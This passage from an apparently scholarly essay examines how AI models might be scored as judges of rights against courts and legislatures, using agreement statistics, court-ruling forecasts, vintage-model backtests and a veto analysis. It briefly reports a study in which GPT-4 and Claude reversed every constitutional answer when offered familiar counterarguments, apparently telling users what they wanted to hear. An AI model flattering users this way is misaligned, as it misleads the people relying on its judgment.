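Order effects are therefore no reason to think AI models are worse moral judges than people. The two are hard to compare because a tester can put a bill to an AI a thousand times, with the clauses shuffled and the names changed, and publish every reversal, but the House of Commons can't repeat its 2011 debate with the speakers in a different order and no memory of the first one. An AI might look less reliable than a legislature only because the legislature's inconsistencies remain hidden.

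### Turning agreement into accuracy scores

Agreement can also count in a judge's favour. If three strangers separately describe the same green van leaving a robbery, they are probably right, because they would be unlikely to all invent the same van.

Mathematicians have used this idea for nearly two centuries. In 1837 Siméon-Denis Poisson used French conviction statistics to estimate how often jurors voted correctly, without knowing which defendants were guilty. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate doctors' error rates when several doctors assess the same patients and nobody knows the right assessment. William Batchelder and Kimball Romney developed "test theory without an answer key", which anthropologists could use to infer, from informants' answers alone, what a community believes and which informants know its customs best.

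To see how such methods work, imagine that an AI, a court and a legislature answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions about rights. The right answer is "yes" to half of them, and each judge is equally accurate on both halves. Their mistakes are also independent, so learning that the AI got a question wrong wouldn't help anyone guess whether the court did. They agree at these rates:

- the AI and the court agree on 74% of questions
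- the AI and the legislature agree on 70%
- the court and the legislature agree on 65%.

The formula for a score against a flawed answer key also gives how often any two judges agree. If their accuracies are *a* and *b*, they agree on a share *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of the questions. Doubling that share and subtracting one gives (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1). The quantity 2*a* − 1, called here the judge's edge, measures how much better a judge is than a coin flip. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one who guesses, and −1 for one who is always wrong.

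The three agreement rates become 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, and each is the product of two judges' edges. Multiplying the two figures that involve the AI and dividing by the third gives the square of the AI's edge: 0.48 × 0.40 ÷ 0.30 = 0.64. The AI's edge is therefore 0.8, which means it is right 90% of the time. The court's edge is 0.48 ÷ 0.8 = 0.6, or 80% accuracy, and the legislature's is 0.40 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, or 75%.

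This looks like exactly what a supporter of the AI needs. But 0.64 has two square roots, and the other one is −0.8.

| Judge | Accuracy in the first solution | Accuracy in the second solution |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 10% |
| Court | 80% | 20% |
| Legislature | 75% | 25% |

Both solutions predict the same pattern of agreement. The AI is the best of the three judges in the first solution and the worst in the second, in which case the country would do better to do the opposite of whatever it recommended. Asking more questions or adding more judges wouldn't show which solution is correct, because swapping which answers count as right and which as wrong on every question doesn't change who agrees with whom.

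#### Choosing between the two solutions

People who use these methods usually choose the first solution by assuming that judges are right more often than not. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) makes this assumption openly. It applies a version of Dawid and Skene's method to more than 250,000 labels from nearly 700 people, who marked which moral values, such as care or loyalty, were expressed in tweets, news articles and Reddit comments. It treats each AI model as one more labeller and starts from a mild assumption that labellers are usually right. With two possible labels, this means expecting 80% accuracy before looking at any data.

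By this measure, the models typically ranked among the best quarter of labellers. They missed moral content 19% of the time on average, compared with 53% for people, but were somewhat more likely to report moral content that wasn't there (16% against 10%). An independent expert reviewed some posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had, and usually agreed with the models.

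The assumption is reasonable for that task. Someone who reads "my heart breaks" for separated children will usually notice that the writer cares about them. The labellers only had to say which values a text expressed, not whether its writer was right.

Assuming that most judges are usually right about contested rights is much closer to taking a side. An abolitionist in a slaveholding society would have had good reason to assume that most judges were usually wrong about slavery. Batchelder and Romney could avoid this problem when they studied customs, because a community's customs are largely what most of its members believe they are. Their method would find the consensus about rights, but the tester would still have to argue that the consensus was true.

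Adding questions with settled answers may not show which solution is right for contested ones, because accuracy on settled questions needn't carry over, as with ETHICS. All three judges would presumably condemn slavery, which fits the first solution and not the second, but the second could still be right for contested questions.

### When judges make the same mistakes

The calculation also assumes that the judges make mistakes independently, and it can go badly wrong when they don't. Suppose two of the three judges are copies of one AI that is right 70% of the time, and the third is a court that is right 80% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the court on 62% of questions. The same arithmetic now gives the AI an accuracy of 100% and the court an accuracy of 62%, because the copies' agreement with each other counts as evidence of their accuracy, and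 the court's disagreement with them counts against the court.

When different AI models agree, their agreement may not count as independent confirmation, because they learn from much of the same text and developers often train them in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more mistakes when they come from the same developer, have the same base architecture, or are more accurate. Agreement between models may therefore become less informative as they improve.

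*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the best of 15 models scored 90.5% on a multiple-choice test of Colombian law, while the majority answer of all 15 scored only 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority answer would be correct on about 98% of questions. For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one model had the right answer, but only someone with the answer key could tell which one.

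Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a figure on the loss. They studied ten AI models acting as judges of other systems' work and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the judges' errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that *n* correlated judges are worth:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

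Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind helps very little. A thousand of them would be worth fewer than five independent judges, and any number of identical copies, with a correlation of 1, would be worth exactly one. The correlation was even higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

Hossain and colleagues could measure these correlations because they had trusted answers to compare the judges with. Without such answers, even a search for contradictions can miss shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models that consistently make the same mistake produce no contradiction to find.

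People's moral mistakes are unlikely to be independent either. People who believe in retribution will tend to agree with each other about sentencing, parole and prisoner voting, and if that outlook is mistaken, they will be wrong about all three together. If a panel is made up of two such camps, a method that rewards agreement will tend to give higher scores to the larger one. The scores would then reflect the size of each camp, although they would look like measurements of accuracy.

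### Condorcet's theorem and the legislature

Defenders of legislatures also argue from numbers, using a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If voters decide independently, and each is more likely than not to choose the better of two answers, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty.

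Under Condorcet's conditions, if nine judges are each right 75% of the time, their majority is right about 95% of the time. If 649 MPs are each right only 55% of the time, their majority is right more than 99% of the time. The chamber is more accurate than the court even though its members are individually less accurate, and an AI could improve on the chamber by less than one percentage point.

Condorcet's theorem doesn't show that any legislature meets its conditions. If the 649 MPs are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right less than 1% of the time, because adding voters makes the majority less reliable when each voter is wrong more often than right. So anyone who wants to use the theorem must first know whether MPs are right more often than not about contested rights. The assumption that they are is the same one that separated the two solutions for the AI, the court and the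 legislature, and Condorcet's proof doesn't support it. The theorem doesn't apply to an indeterminate question, since neither answer is better.

MPs also don't decide independently. They listen to the same speeches, read the same newspapers and usually vote with their party. If one party has a majority and all its members follow their leader, the chamber is exactly as accurate as that leader. Even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of having many voters. With the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found among AI judges, 649 voters would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. If five independent voters are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right only 59% of the time.

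In 2011, MPs split 234 to 22 in a vote on prisoner voting. If 256 people had judged the question independently, each slightly more likely than not to be right, they would have split about 141 to 115, and a result as lopsided as the real one would practically never happen. Either the question was easy, and nearly all of those MPs were right or nearly all were wrong for similar reasons, or the MPs who turned up to vote already had a great deal in common. Ministers and Labour's shadow cabinet had been told to abstain, so the second explanation is at least partly right.

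Disagreement between countries is further evidence against taking the theorem literally. If every legislature were right more than 99% of the time, two legislatures would almost never give opposite answers to the same question. Yet the British government's survey at the time of *Hirst* found eighteen countries that let all prisoners vote and thirteen that let none. Some of the eighteen may have let all prisoners vote without thinking they had to, and the right answer might vary with a country's history. But if each country's rule reflected its legislature's view of what the right to vote requires, and the right requires the same thing everywhere, at least thirteen of those thirty-one legislatures were wrong.

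## Court rulings, later generations and factual forecasts as stand-ins for the truth

Comparing European countries suggests that at least thirteen legislatures were wrong about prisoner voting, but it doesn't show which ones. To find out, a tester needs another source of answers. Courts have ruled on many rights questions, later generations have made up their minds about some old ones, and factual predictions can be checked against what happens. A tester could build an answer key from any of these, but the choice would affect what the scores mean and which side they help.

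### Predicting the judges in Strasbourg

*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) was the first systematic attempt to predict that court's rulings from text alone. The team collected 584 cases about torture, fair trials and private life, choosing them so that the state had lost exactly half. Their program learned which words and phrases went with each result, and it matched the court 79% of the time on average. According to *The Judge Variable* (2025), a later team reached 82% with about 11,000 cases. In *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* (2019), O'Sullivan and Beel used a test they considered more realistic and got 69% across twelve articles of the Convention.

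Much of this work predicts rulings only in a loose sense. Aletras's program read published judgments with the outcome removed. The court itself writes the account of the facts in a judgment, and the writer may already know who won, so they can leave out facts that made no difference and dwell on those that did. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged the problem and called the judgments a crude proxy for the original applications, which they couldn't obtain.

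Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, point out a more obvious fault in the 2016 data, which still contained some of the court's arguments referring to the outcome. They also measured how much a program's accuracy improves when it reads a text written after the outcome is known. When the court asks a government to answer a complaint, it publishes a summary of the case, often years before the ruling. The researchers trained three programs on these summaries and then on the facts in the final judgments, testing them on the same cases each time. The table shows the best program's accuracy next to the score for answering "violation" every time.

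| Year of ruling | Using the final judgment (%) | Using the earlier summary (%) | Always "violation" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87 | 68 | 60 |
| 2019 | 92 | 67 | 58 |
| 2020 | 62 | 65 | 67 |

In 2018 and 2019, programs that forecast rulings in advance were about 20 points less accurate than programs that worked from the judgment. Hindsight may not explain the whole difference, since the summaries used for forecasting give only the applicant's side. The researchers couldn't explain the 2020 results, in which always answering "violation" would have beaten every program.

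It isn't clear that newer language models avoid this problem. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom of expression cases, again taken from the final judgments. The model was right in 77% to 82% of the 22 cases they report, depending on its instructions. The court had found a violation in 77%, so the model's best result was only one case better than always answering "violation". That sample is too small to show whether the model has modest skill or none.

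Law students also rated how thoroughly the model reasoned, and their ratings barely correlated with whether it predicted the ruling (0.08). In one case, a Turkish prison had withheld photocopies and printouts from an inmate. The model missed the practical point that persuaded the court, which was that staff couldn't check large amounts of such material for hidden messages. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) also reports that models' reasons for predicting violations differ substantially from those of legal experts.

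### What a perfect score against rulings would show

An AI that predicted every ruling correctly would score 100%, but so would the court, because the answer key consists of its own decisions. The AI can therefore never beat the court, and it loses a point whenever its answer is better than the judges' answer.

American courts struck down about 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935, a period lawyers call the *Lochner* era after a 1905 ruling against a limit on bakers' working hours. Waldron notes that even defenders of judicial review count these rulings among its bad results. If an AI had been graded on whether its answers matched the courts' rulings, it would have received full marks for repeating their mistakes.

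Such a key also marks the courts correct in every conflict with a legislature, so the legislature's score depends largely on which cases the tester includes. In the data from 2016, the states would score 50%, because the researchers chose equal numbers of wins and losses. They would score 42% on Medvedeva's cases from 2019 and 23% on Raina's.

Those figures leave out most of the complaints the court turned away, although Medvedeva's cases include some that it rejected on their merits. Aletras and colleagues report that in 2015 the court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and gave 891 judgments. If a tester counted each rejection as a win for the state, the states would have been right about 99% of the time, even if they had lost all 891 judgments. Counting rejections this way would be no fairer than leaving them out, because an applicant can fail on procedural grounds without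 anyone deciding whether the state violated a right. Waldron also points out that much of the court's work is reviewing what officials have done, so many of the cases have little to do with legislatures.

A government could still use a good forecast to estimate whether a bill would survive a challenge in Strasbourg. It would learn how the judges were likely to rule, just as Delphi's users learned what crowdworkers were likely to think.

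### When the answer depends on the method

The United States Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022, holding in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion. A year later, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, it ruled against the use of race in university admissions. Anyone scoring an AI against the court's rulings would have had to reverse the answers they counted as correct on both questions.

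Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, put the two questions to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They told each model to write as a Supreme Court justice and to apply the law as it stood on 1 June 2022, before *Dobbs*. They varied the method of interpretation:

- In one version, they specified no method.
- In another, the model had to be a liberal "living constitutionalist", who lets the Constitution's meaning develop with society.
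- In a third, it had to be an originalist, who holds that the words keep the meaning the public gave them when they became law.
- The last version described originalism at greater length. It said that the original meaning is often unclear, and that judges may then rely on precedent and moral reasoning.

The two models gave the same answers as each other throughout. (Viability is the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb.)

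| Method | Are all bans on abortion before viability unconstitutional? | Should the court stop universities considering race? |
|---|---|---|
| None specified | Yes | No |
| Living constitutionalism | Yes | No |
| Originalism, short description | No | Yes |
| Originalism, long description | Yes | Yes |

The last answer is uncertain because, according to the article's text, the models followed precedent on both questions under the long description, which would make the answer "No".

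Coan and Surden then gave the models standard counterarguments to each answer and asked them to reconsider. Both models reversed their answers in all eight cases. If each question has one right answer, half of their answers across the two rounds were wrong. A good argument can justify changing an answer, but any first-year law student could have made these arguments, and they were probably already in the models' training data. Coan and Surden suspect the models were telling users what they seemed to want to hear. They warn that this was "not a robust experiment", and both models are now old.

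A better model might keep its answer when faced with familiar objections, but it would still have to answer differently when told to use a different method. If nobody specifies a method, the model will in effect choose one. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), a shorter version of the article, Coan and Surden ask whether the Third Amendment, which restricts the housing of soldiers in private homes, stops a state governor from moving into someone's house uninvited. ChatGPT said no, because a governor isn't a soldier. Claude said yes, because the amendment exists to protect homes from the government. Coan and Surden propose a "law of conservation of judgment", by which a value judgment removed from one stage of a decision turns up at another.

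If a tester avoided choosing a method by using whichever one best matched the court's rulings, the result would depend on the court's current majority. Before *Dobbs*, the tester would have picked living constitutionalism or no method at all, since both matched the law on both questions. After *Harvard*, the short description of originalism would have been the best match.

### Rulings that later generations condemned

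In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), it upheld 6–3 the conviction of a Japanese American citizen who had refused to leave his home area after the army barred people of Japanese ancestry from it. Both rulings are now notorious, and in 2018 Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided".

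A tester who scored an AI against the court's view at the time would have marked it down for condemning *Dred Scott* (1857) or *Korematsu* (1944). Scoring it against later opinion corrects this, and an AI that got both cases right would score higher than the court. This standard also doesn't automatically favour courts or legislatures, because later critics fault the judges both for overriding Congress in *Dred Scott* and for declining to stop the government in *Korematsu*.

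Waldron similarly appeals to outcomes. In the 1960s, the British Parliament liberalised abortion law, legalised homosexual acts between consenting adults and abolished the death penalty for murder. He says these liberal results cast doubt on the idea that majorities won't uphold the rights of minorities. This will persuade readers who approve of the results, but an opponent of abortion could count the abortion reform as a failure to protect a minority.

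### Sending a model back in time

A modern AI proves nothing by condemning *Dred Scott*, because it has read thousands of texts that do the same. A backtest is a way round this. Investors use the term for trying out a trading rule on old prices, and a tester could do something similar with rights:

1. Choose a date, such as 1850, and train a model only on texts written before it.
2. List rights questions that divided people at the time but have since been settled.
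3. Ask the model for its verdict on each.
4. Score its verdicts against the settled answers, and score the courts and legislatures of the time in the same way.

If a model trained on texts from before 1850 condemned slavery and supported votes for women more reliably than Congress did, it would have avoided some of the prejudices of that period. This would be better evidence of accuracy than a high score on ETHICS, because people disagreed about these questions when the texts were written.

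Developers have already built models that could take such a test. The AI researcher Owain Evans calls them "vintage" models in his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*. One, talkie, has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on English texts from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model about half that size whose knowledge stops in 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about Polish models trained on texts from before 1918, lists another family of models, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

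The makers have used these models to study other things. *Introducing talkie* describes a test of whether talkie could learn to write short computer programs from a few examples. Luo and colleagues asked their model about 2,344 historical events to see what it knew and whether it had learned anything from after 1913.

Modern text leaking into a vintage model's training data is a serious problem, since a modern preface to a Victorian novel could reveal how a dispute ended. Teaching the model to answer questions can also introduce modern views. According to the developers' page, talkie-lm, they trained the chat version partly by having a language model judge its answers. If the judge was a modern model, the chat version could have picked up some of its moral opinions. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by restricting the answers in this stage of training to vocabulary from historical documents.

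The surviving texts also give a lopsided picture of the past. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* reports researchers' concern that elites wrote most of these texts. A training set of books and newspapers from before 1850 would contain far more writing by slaveholders than by enslaved people.

### Scoring models on moral progress

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a moral backtest. Qiu and colleagues made 18 historical models, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, by further training Meta's Llama 3, a modern model, on texts from each century. This takes much less compute than training from scratch, but *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a classical Chinese model, points out that a modern model adapted in this way has no real cutoff. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns that such models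 may import present-day norms. Qiu and colleagues found that their models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

The researchers summarised each model's values in 19 numbers, based on its answers to questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews. One of their tests, PG-Predict, shows an AI what people valued in each century in turn and measures how close its own values come to those of later centuries. If sim(*k*) is the AI's similarity to century *k*, counting from 1 to 9, its score at each step is

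Σ (for *m* = 1 to 9) of the largest sim(*k*) with *k* ≥ *m*.

The first term is the AI's best match with any of the nine centuries, the second is its best match with any century from the fourteenth on, and the last is its match with the twenty-first. If a perfect match is worth one point, an AI that matched only the thirteenth century would score 1, while one that matched only the twenty-first would score 9.

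The method with the highest total, 31.7, only adjusted the AI to each new century. Methods that projected the trend forward scored at most 31.3. With a different training technique, projecting the trend scored higher, 29.5 to 23.3. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

They also say that they make no assumptions about the direction of moral progress. They don't specify which values are better, but their scoring assumes that later ones are. If Europe had embraced slavery in the nineteenth century instead of abolishing it, an AI that anticipated the change would have scored well.

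### Whether later means better

There are good reasons to trust later opinion on some questions. In 1850 nobody had seen a country in which all women could vote, and now almost everyone has. Women, former slaves and their descendants have also joined arguments that once went on without them. People of any period could accept that judgment tends to improve with more experience and with hearing from more people.

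Each generation will find progress if it scores the past against its own opinions. A society whose views on twenty questions change at random might switch sides on ten of them over a century. Its people would then say that their ancestors were right about ten of the questions and that they themselves are right about all twenty. They would see the same improvement whichever ten views had changed.

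Real societies have also moved backwards. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred American states from denying anyone the vote because of race, and Black men voted and held office across the South. By the early 1900s, southern states had used poll taxes, literacy tests and other devices to take the vote from most Black men, and much of white America accepted this. Someone running a backtest in 1905 might have marked a model from 1870 as wrong for supporting Black men's right to vote, while a tester today would mark it as right. Today's tester is correct because racial equality is just, and would still be correct if the two tests had happened in the opposite order.

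The tester could instead define progress by its content. *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern* (2023) says that scholars disagree about what moral progress is, but many think it involves growing concern for the welfare of others. A tester using this definition could count the loss of Black voting rights as a step back. But the definition seems to favour prisoners in the dispute about whether they should vote, before anyone has heard the case for the ban. It also gives no clear answer on abortion, where one side wants more concern for the fetus and the other for the woman.

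A list of famous reforms would also be too easy. If the questions were about slavery, votes for women, segregation and homosexuality, a model could get them all right by always siding with whoever was asking for rights, much like predicting Strasbourg rulings by always answering "violation". The tester would need to add claims to rights that later generations rejected, such as the slaveholders' property claim in *Dred Scott* and the employers' freedom-of-contract claim in *Lochner*. Getting both kinds right would be much better evidence of accuracy.

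### The questions that happened to settle

Suppose a tester finds 100 rights questions that divided people in 1900, of which 40 have since been settled. A vintage model gives today's answer to 36 of the 40. Even if today's answers are all correct, its accuracy on the full 100 could be anywhere from 36% to 96%, because nobody knows the answers to the other 60.

Questions that settle are probably different from those that don't, so the tester could be wrong to narrow this range by assuming that the model did equally well on the unsettled ones. Some disputes ended because one side depended on false beliefs, for example about the intelligence of women. A model that identified those beliefs as false might be no better at weighing punishment against equal citizenship, which people dispute even when they agree on the facts. An AI reviewing new laws would have to rule on both kinds of question, and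 nobody could reliably tell it which was which.

Some disputes also end because one side loses power. The Union's victory in 1865 settled the question of slavery in American law, but a Confederate victory would not have made slavery just. An answer key based on settled opinion would give opinions changed by war the same weight as opinions changed by argument.

Even a convincing result would be about a different AI from the one people might want to place above a legislature. That model would have been trained on modern texts, so it couldn't be tested this way. Developers would struggle to build an equally capable vintage model because so little old text survives. Raina and colleagues faced a similar trade-off with the Strasbourg rulings. They used only very recent cases to reduce the risk that the model had already been trained on the outcomes. Using older cases safely would have required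 an older, weaker model.

Someone could instead seal a modern AI's verdicts on today's contested rights questions and open them in fifty years. The AI couldn't have read the answers, but the legislature would get the results long after it had to decide. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) studies forecasts of changing values using the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. A tester could score short-range forecasts like these much sooner. But a forecast that most people will oppose the ban in ten years can come true even if the ban is just.

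A backtest would still be worth running, mainly because a failure would be informative. If vintage models only repeated the majority opinion of their time, people would have good reason to doubt that a modern AI trained in a similar way could avoid today's prejudices.

### Separating the facts from the values

Part of the dispute over prisoner voting is about facts, which a tester can check without trusting judges or later generations.

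| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The threat of losing the vote deters crime | Compare crime before and after a country changes its rule |
| Prisoners who can vote reoffend less after release | In Scotland, compare prisoners with sentences just under and just over twelve months |
| Prisoners' votes would change election results | Compare the number who vote with the margins of victory |
| A person who commits a serious crime forfeits an equal say | No observation would settle this |

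Forecasters often use the Brier score for claims like the first three. They state the probability that something will happen, and the tester squares the difference between that probability and the result, which is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an AI gives an 80% chance that Scottish prisoners who can vote will reoffend less, an MP gives it 30%, and a study finds that they do. The AI scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and the MP scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49.

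One forecast proves little, but a few hundred could show whether the AI predicts the effects of laws better than MPs do. Supporters and opponents of the ban could both accept the result without changing their position on it, as Waldron requires. But the tester could use only questions that researchers had managed to answer. For example, the Scottish comparison might be too small to show anything, because few people on short sentences are in prison on any given polling day.

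Better forecasts help settle a moral dispute only when the two sides share the relevant values. If both sides think a ban on voting by serious offenders is justified only if it reduces crime, evidence about crime could show which of them is right. But no reoffending rate would count against the view that these offenders deserve to lose the vote whatever the effect on crime.

A tester could find out how common each kind of disagreement is. Before a study began, the tester would ask every MP how they would vote if the ban turned out to reduce reoffending, and how they would vote if it increased it. An MP who gave the same answer both times wouldn't be basing their vote on the ban's effect on reoffending. Some MPs would wrongly predict that they would change their vote, since people who lose a favourite argument often find another. The survey would therefore probably make the dispute look more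 factual than it is.

Suppose that an AI and a legislature disagree on 100 of 1,000 laws, and that 30 of these disagreements depend only on facts. Later evidence shows that the AI was right about 27 of the 30. The other 70 depend on values, and the AI could be right about anywhere from none to all of them, so its total is between 27 and 97 of the 100. Over all 1,000 laws, the accuracy gap could be anything from 4.6 percentage points in the legislature's favour to 9.4 in the AI's.

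To prove that the AI was more accurate overall, the tester would have to show from the facts alone that the AI was right about more than half of the disputed laws. Here that would take at least 51 factual disagreements, but there are only 30. An excellent record on facts could narrow the range, but it would settle the comparison only if most disagreements about rights were really disagreements about facts.

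The record could still justify giving the AI a more limited job. Parliament could pass a law that ends the ban on prisoner voting if the ban increases reoffending, and let the AI decide whether it does. MPs would then have made the value judgment themselves by choosing reoffending as the test.

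## Grounds for trusting or distrusting a judge without an accuracy score

In most legal systems, a judge who owns shares in a company may not hear a case against it. People accept this rule without knowing who ought to win the case or how often shareholding judges get cases wrong. If similar reasoning applies to disputes about rights, citizens might have grounds for preferring an AI to a legislature, or the reverse, even though nobody can measure the accuracy of either.

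### Biases that people can see without an answer key

Aileen Kavanagh and Joseph Raz both think people can have reasons to trust or distrust a judge without an accuracy score. Kavanagh, whom Waldron quotes, says that people can compare courts and legislatures on "general institutional considerations", such as what influences their decisions and how an individual can bring a claim. Raz adds that certain factors, such as self-interest, cloud judgment, and that people can establish that these factors are present "even without knowledge of the content of the rights concerned".

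Doherty and Pevnick support this kind of argument with evidence about American voters. In a 1985 study, about 90% of the public said they supported free speech whatever the speaker's views. In a later survey about particular speakers, 80% would let a socialist give a speech in their community, 62% a racist, and 43% an anti-American Muslim. In a study of three decades of ballot measures, voters approved more than three-quarters of those restricting civil rights, but only a third of all substantive measures. Legislators seeking re-election therefore have an incentive to be hard on unpopular groups, especially groups without votes, such as criminals. Judges with life terms can side with these groups without losing their jobs.

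Prisoner voting fits this description closely. MPs may lose votes if they attack the ban, but the prisoners it covers can't vote against MPs who defend it. That is a reason to be wary of Parliament's verdict, whichever answer is right. The evidence isn't completely neutral, though, because someone had to decide which ballot measures restricted civil rights, and supporters of those measures might say they were protecting other rights.

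Waldron answers that reasons of this kind can count for or against trusting judges, and Raz admits this. People with nothing at stake may not try hard to find out what is just, or may be unable to appreciate the plight of a group they don't belong to. Legislatures have elected representatives partly so that affected people can explain what a law would do to them. The pressures that sway legislators can also sway judges. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), for example, the United States Supreme Court struck down a state law meant to protect Black Americans from slave-catchers. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet adds that judges have interests of their own, such as their reputation among the people they mix with.

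The best reply to Waldron is that the biases of legislators and judges needn't be equally strong on every question. Electoral pressure is weak when a law affects everyone and strong when it affects only people who cannot vote. Doherty and Pevnick similarly argue that Tushnet's objection doesn't show that a judge's concern for reputation does the same kind of damage as a legislator's need for votes. So the argument from bias supports checking Parliament on particular kinds of law better than it supports trusting someone else about rights in general.

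### What might bias an AI

An AI has no seat to lose, but it also cannot go to prison, lose the vote or become a victim of crime, so Raz's worry about people with nothing at stake applies to it more than to any human judge. An AI may have read thousands of accounts by prisoners and victims, but the people who write such accounts may not be typical of prisoners and victims.

The people who build and run the AI have stakes in its decisions. Aziz Huq, a legal scholar quoted in *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox 2026), calls the lack of reasoned judgments in machine decisions "something of an optical illusion", because developers build those judgments into the system before anyone uses it. A developer might also have a direct interest in a law under review, such as a tax on AI companies.

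A tester can look for many of these biases without an answer key.

| Source of bias | What it might do | A way to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's interests | Favour laws that benefit the developer | Change which company the law would help |
| Training data | Repeat the prejudices of the people who wrote most of it | Change the group whose rights are in dispute |
| Instructions | Build in one side's method or values | Publish them, and let critics run the AI with others |
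| Training to please users | Side with whoever is asking | Have each side put the same question |

Most of these grounds are consistency tests, which are easier to run on an AI than on 650 MPs. The tests would miss a bias that affected every case in the same way, such as a habit of siding with anyone who claims a right. A hidden bias could also do more damage in an AI than in an MP. MPs have different constituents, friends and ambitions, so some of their biases cancel out, whereas one change to an AI's instructions could tilt every verdict it gives.

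A clean result would give people on both sides some reason to trust the AI, as Waldron asks, but it wouldn't show that the AI was accurate.

### A second veto

Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, grants for the sake of argument that courts identify rights no better than legislatures do. He still thinks there is a case for giving both a veto, because he considers it worse to let through a law that violates a right than to block a legitimate law in the mistaken belief that it violates one.

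Fallon compares this to the American federal jury, whose twelve members must all agree to convict. A majority vote with a lower standard of proof would produce more correct verdicts overall, but it would also convict more innocent people. Most people think convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty, so they accept a less accurate system that produces fewer wrongful convictions.

Suppose a legislature misses 20% of the laws that violate rights and an AI misses 30%. Each also wrongly blocks 10% of legitimate laws, and their errors are independent. A law takes effect only if both approve it.

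| | Legislature alone | AI alone | Both must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-violating laws that get through | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Legitimate laws blocked | 10% | 10% | 19% |

A bad law gets through only if the legislature and the AI both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time. Together they also block 19% of good laws, since a good law gets past both only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Although the AI is a worse judge than the legislature here, adding its veto cuts rights violations by more than two-thirds.

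Whether this is a good bargain depends on how many proposed laws violate rights. If 100 of 1,000 bills do, the AI's veto stops 14 more violations and costs 81 more legitimate laws. It is worthwhile only if a violation is at least 81/14, or about 5.8, times as bad as the loss of a legitimate law. In general, let *v* be the share of bills that violate rights, *m*₁ and *m*₂ the miss rates of the legislature and the AI, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ their rates of wrongful blocking. A violation must then be at least this many times as bad:

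(1 − *v*)(1 − *b*₁)*b*₂ ÷ (*v* *m*₁(1 − *m*₂))

The ratio would be 0.6 if half of all bills violated rights and about 64 if one in a hundred did. Fallon says most people would let three, five or perhaps nine guilty defendants go free to avoid convicting one innocent person, but not thousands. By that standard, a ratio of 5.8 might be acceptable, but 64 would not.

A lower miss rate isn't evidence that the second judge has any judgment. Blocking half of all laws by coin toss would cut the miss rate from 20% to 10%, but it would also raise the share of legitimate laws blocked from 10% to 55%. Fallon asks why, if vetoes are so useful, a country should stop at two or three. He answers that the harm from both kinds of error matters, and that vetoes should go to institutions with distinctive perspectives. He thinks courts qualify because they see concrete cases that legislators may not have foreseen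 and because judges' training makes them attentive to rights as people have historically understood them.

Fallon's argument therefore doesn't require the second judge to be more accurate than the first, but it does depend on the miss rates and the share of bills that violate rights. Nobody can find these out without knowing which bills violate rights. He admits that he has no formula for weighing the two kinds of error, and that people would disagree about what counts as an error and how bad each one is.

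He has a strong reply to critics who therefore want to set outcomes aside. Deciding that outcomes are too uncertain to matter could itself turn out badly. A country that refuses a second veto accepts the legislature's rights violations, whether or not anyone can count them.

#### If both make the same mistakes

The 6% figure depends on the errors being independent. If the AI misses every law that the legislature misses, 20% of rights-violating laws will still get through despite the second veto, which could also block up to another 10% of legitimate laws. At the other extreme, the AI might catch everything the legislature misses, reducing the joint miss rate to zero.

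AI models share errors with one another, and an AI could also share a legislature's errors, because the people whose writing trained it may hold the same prejudices as the MPs' voters. In that case, the second veto would be least useful against violations that most of the public didn't recognise.

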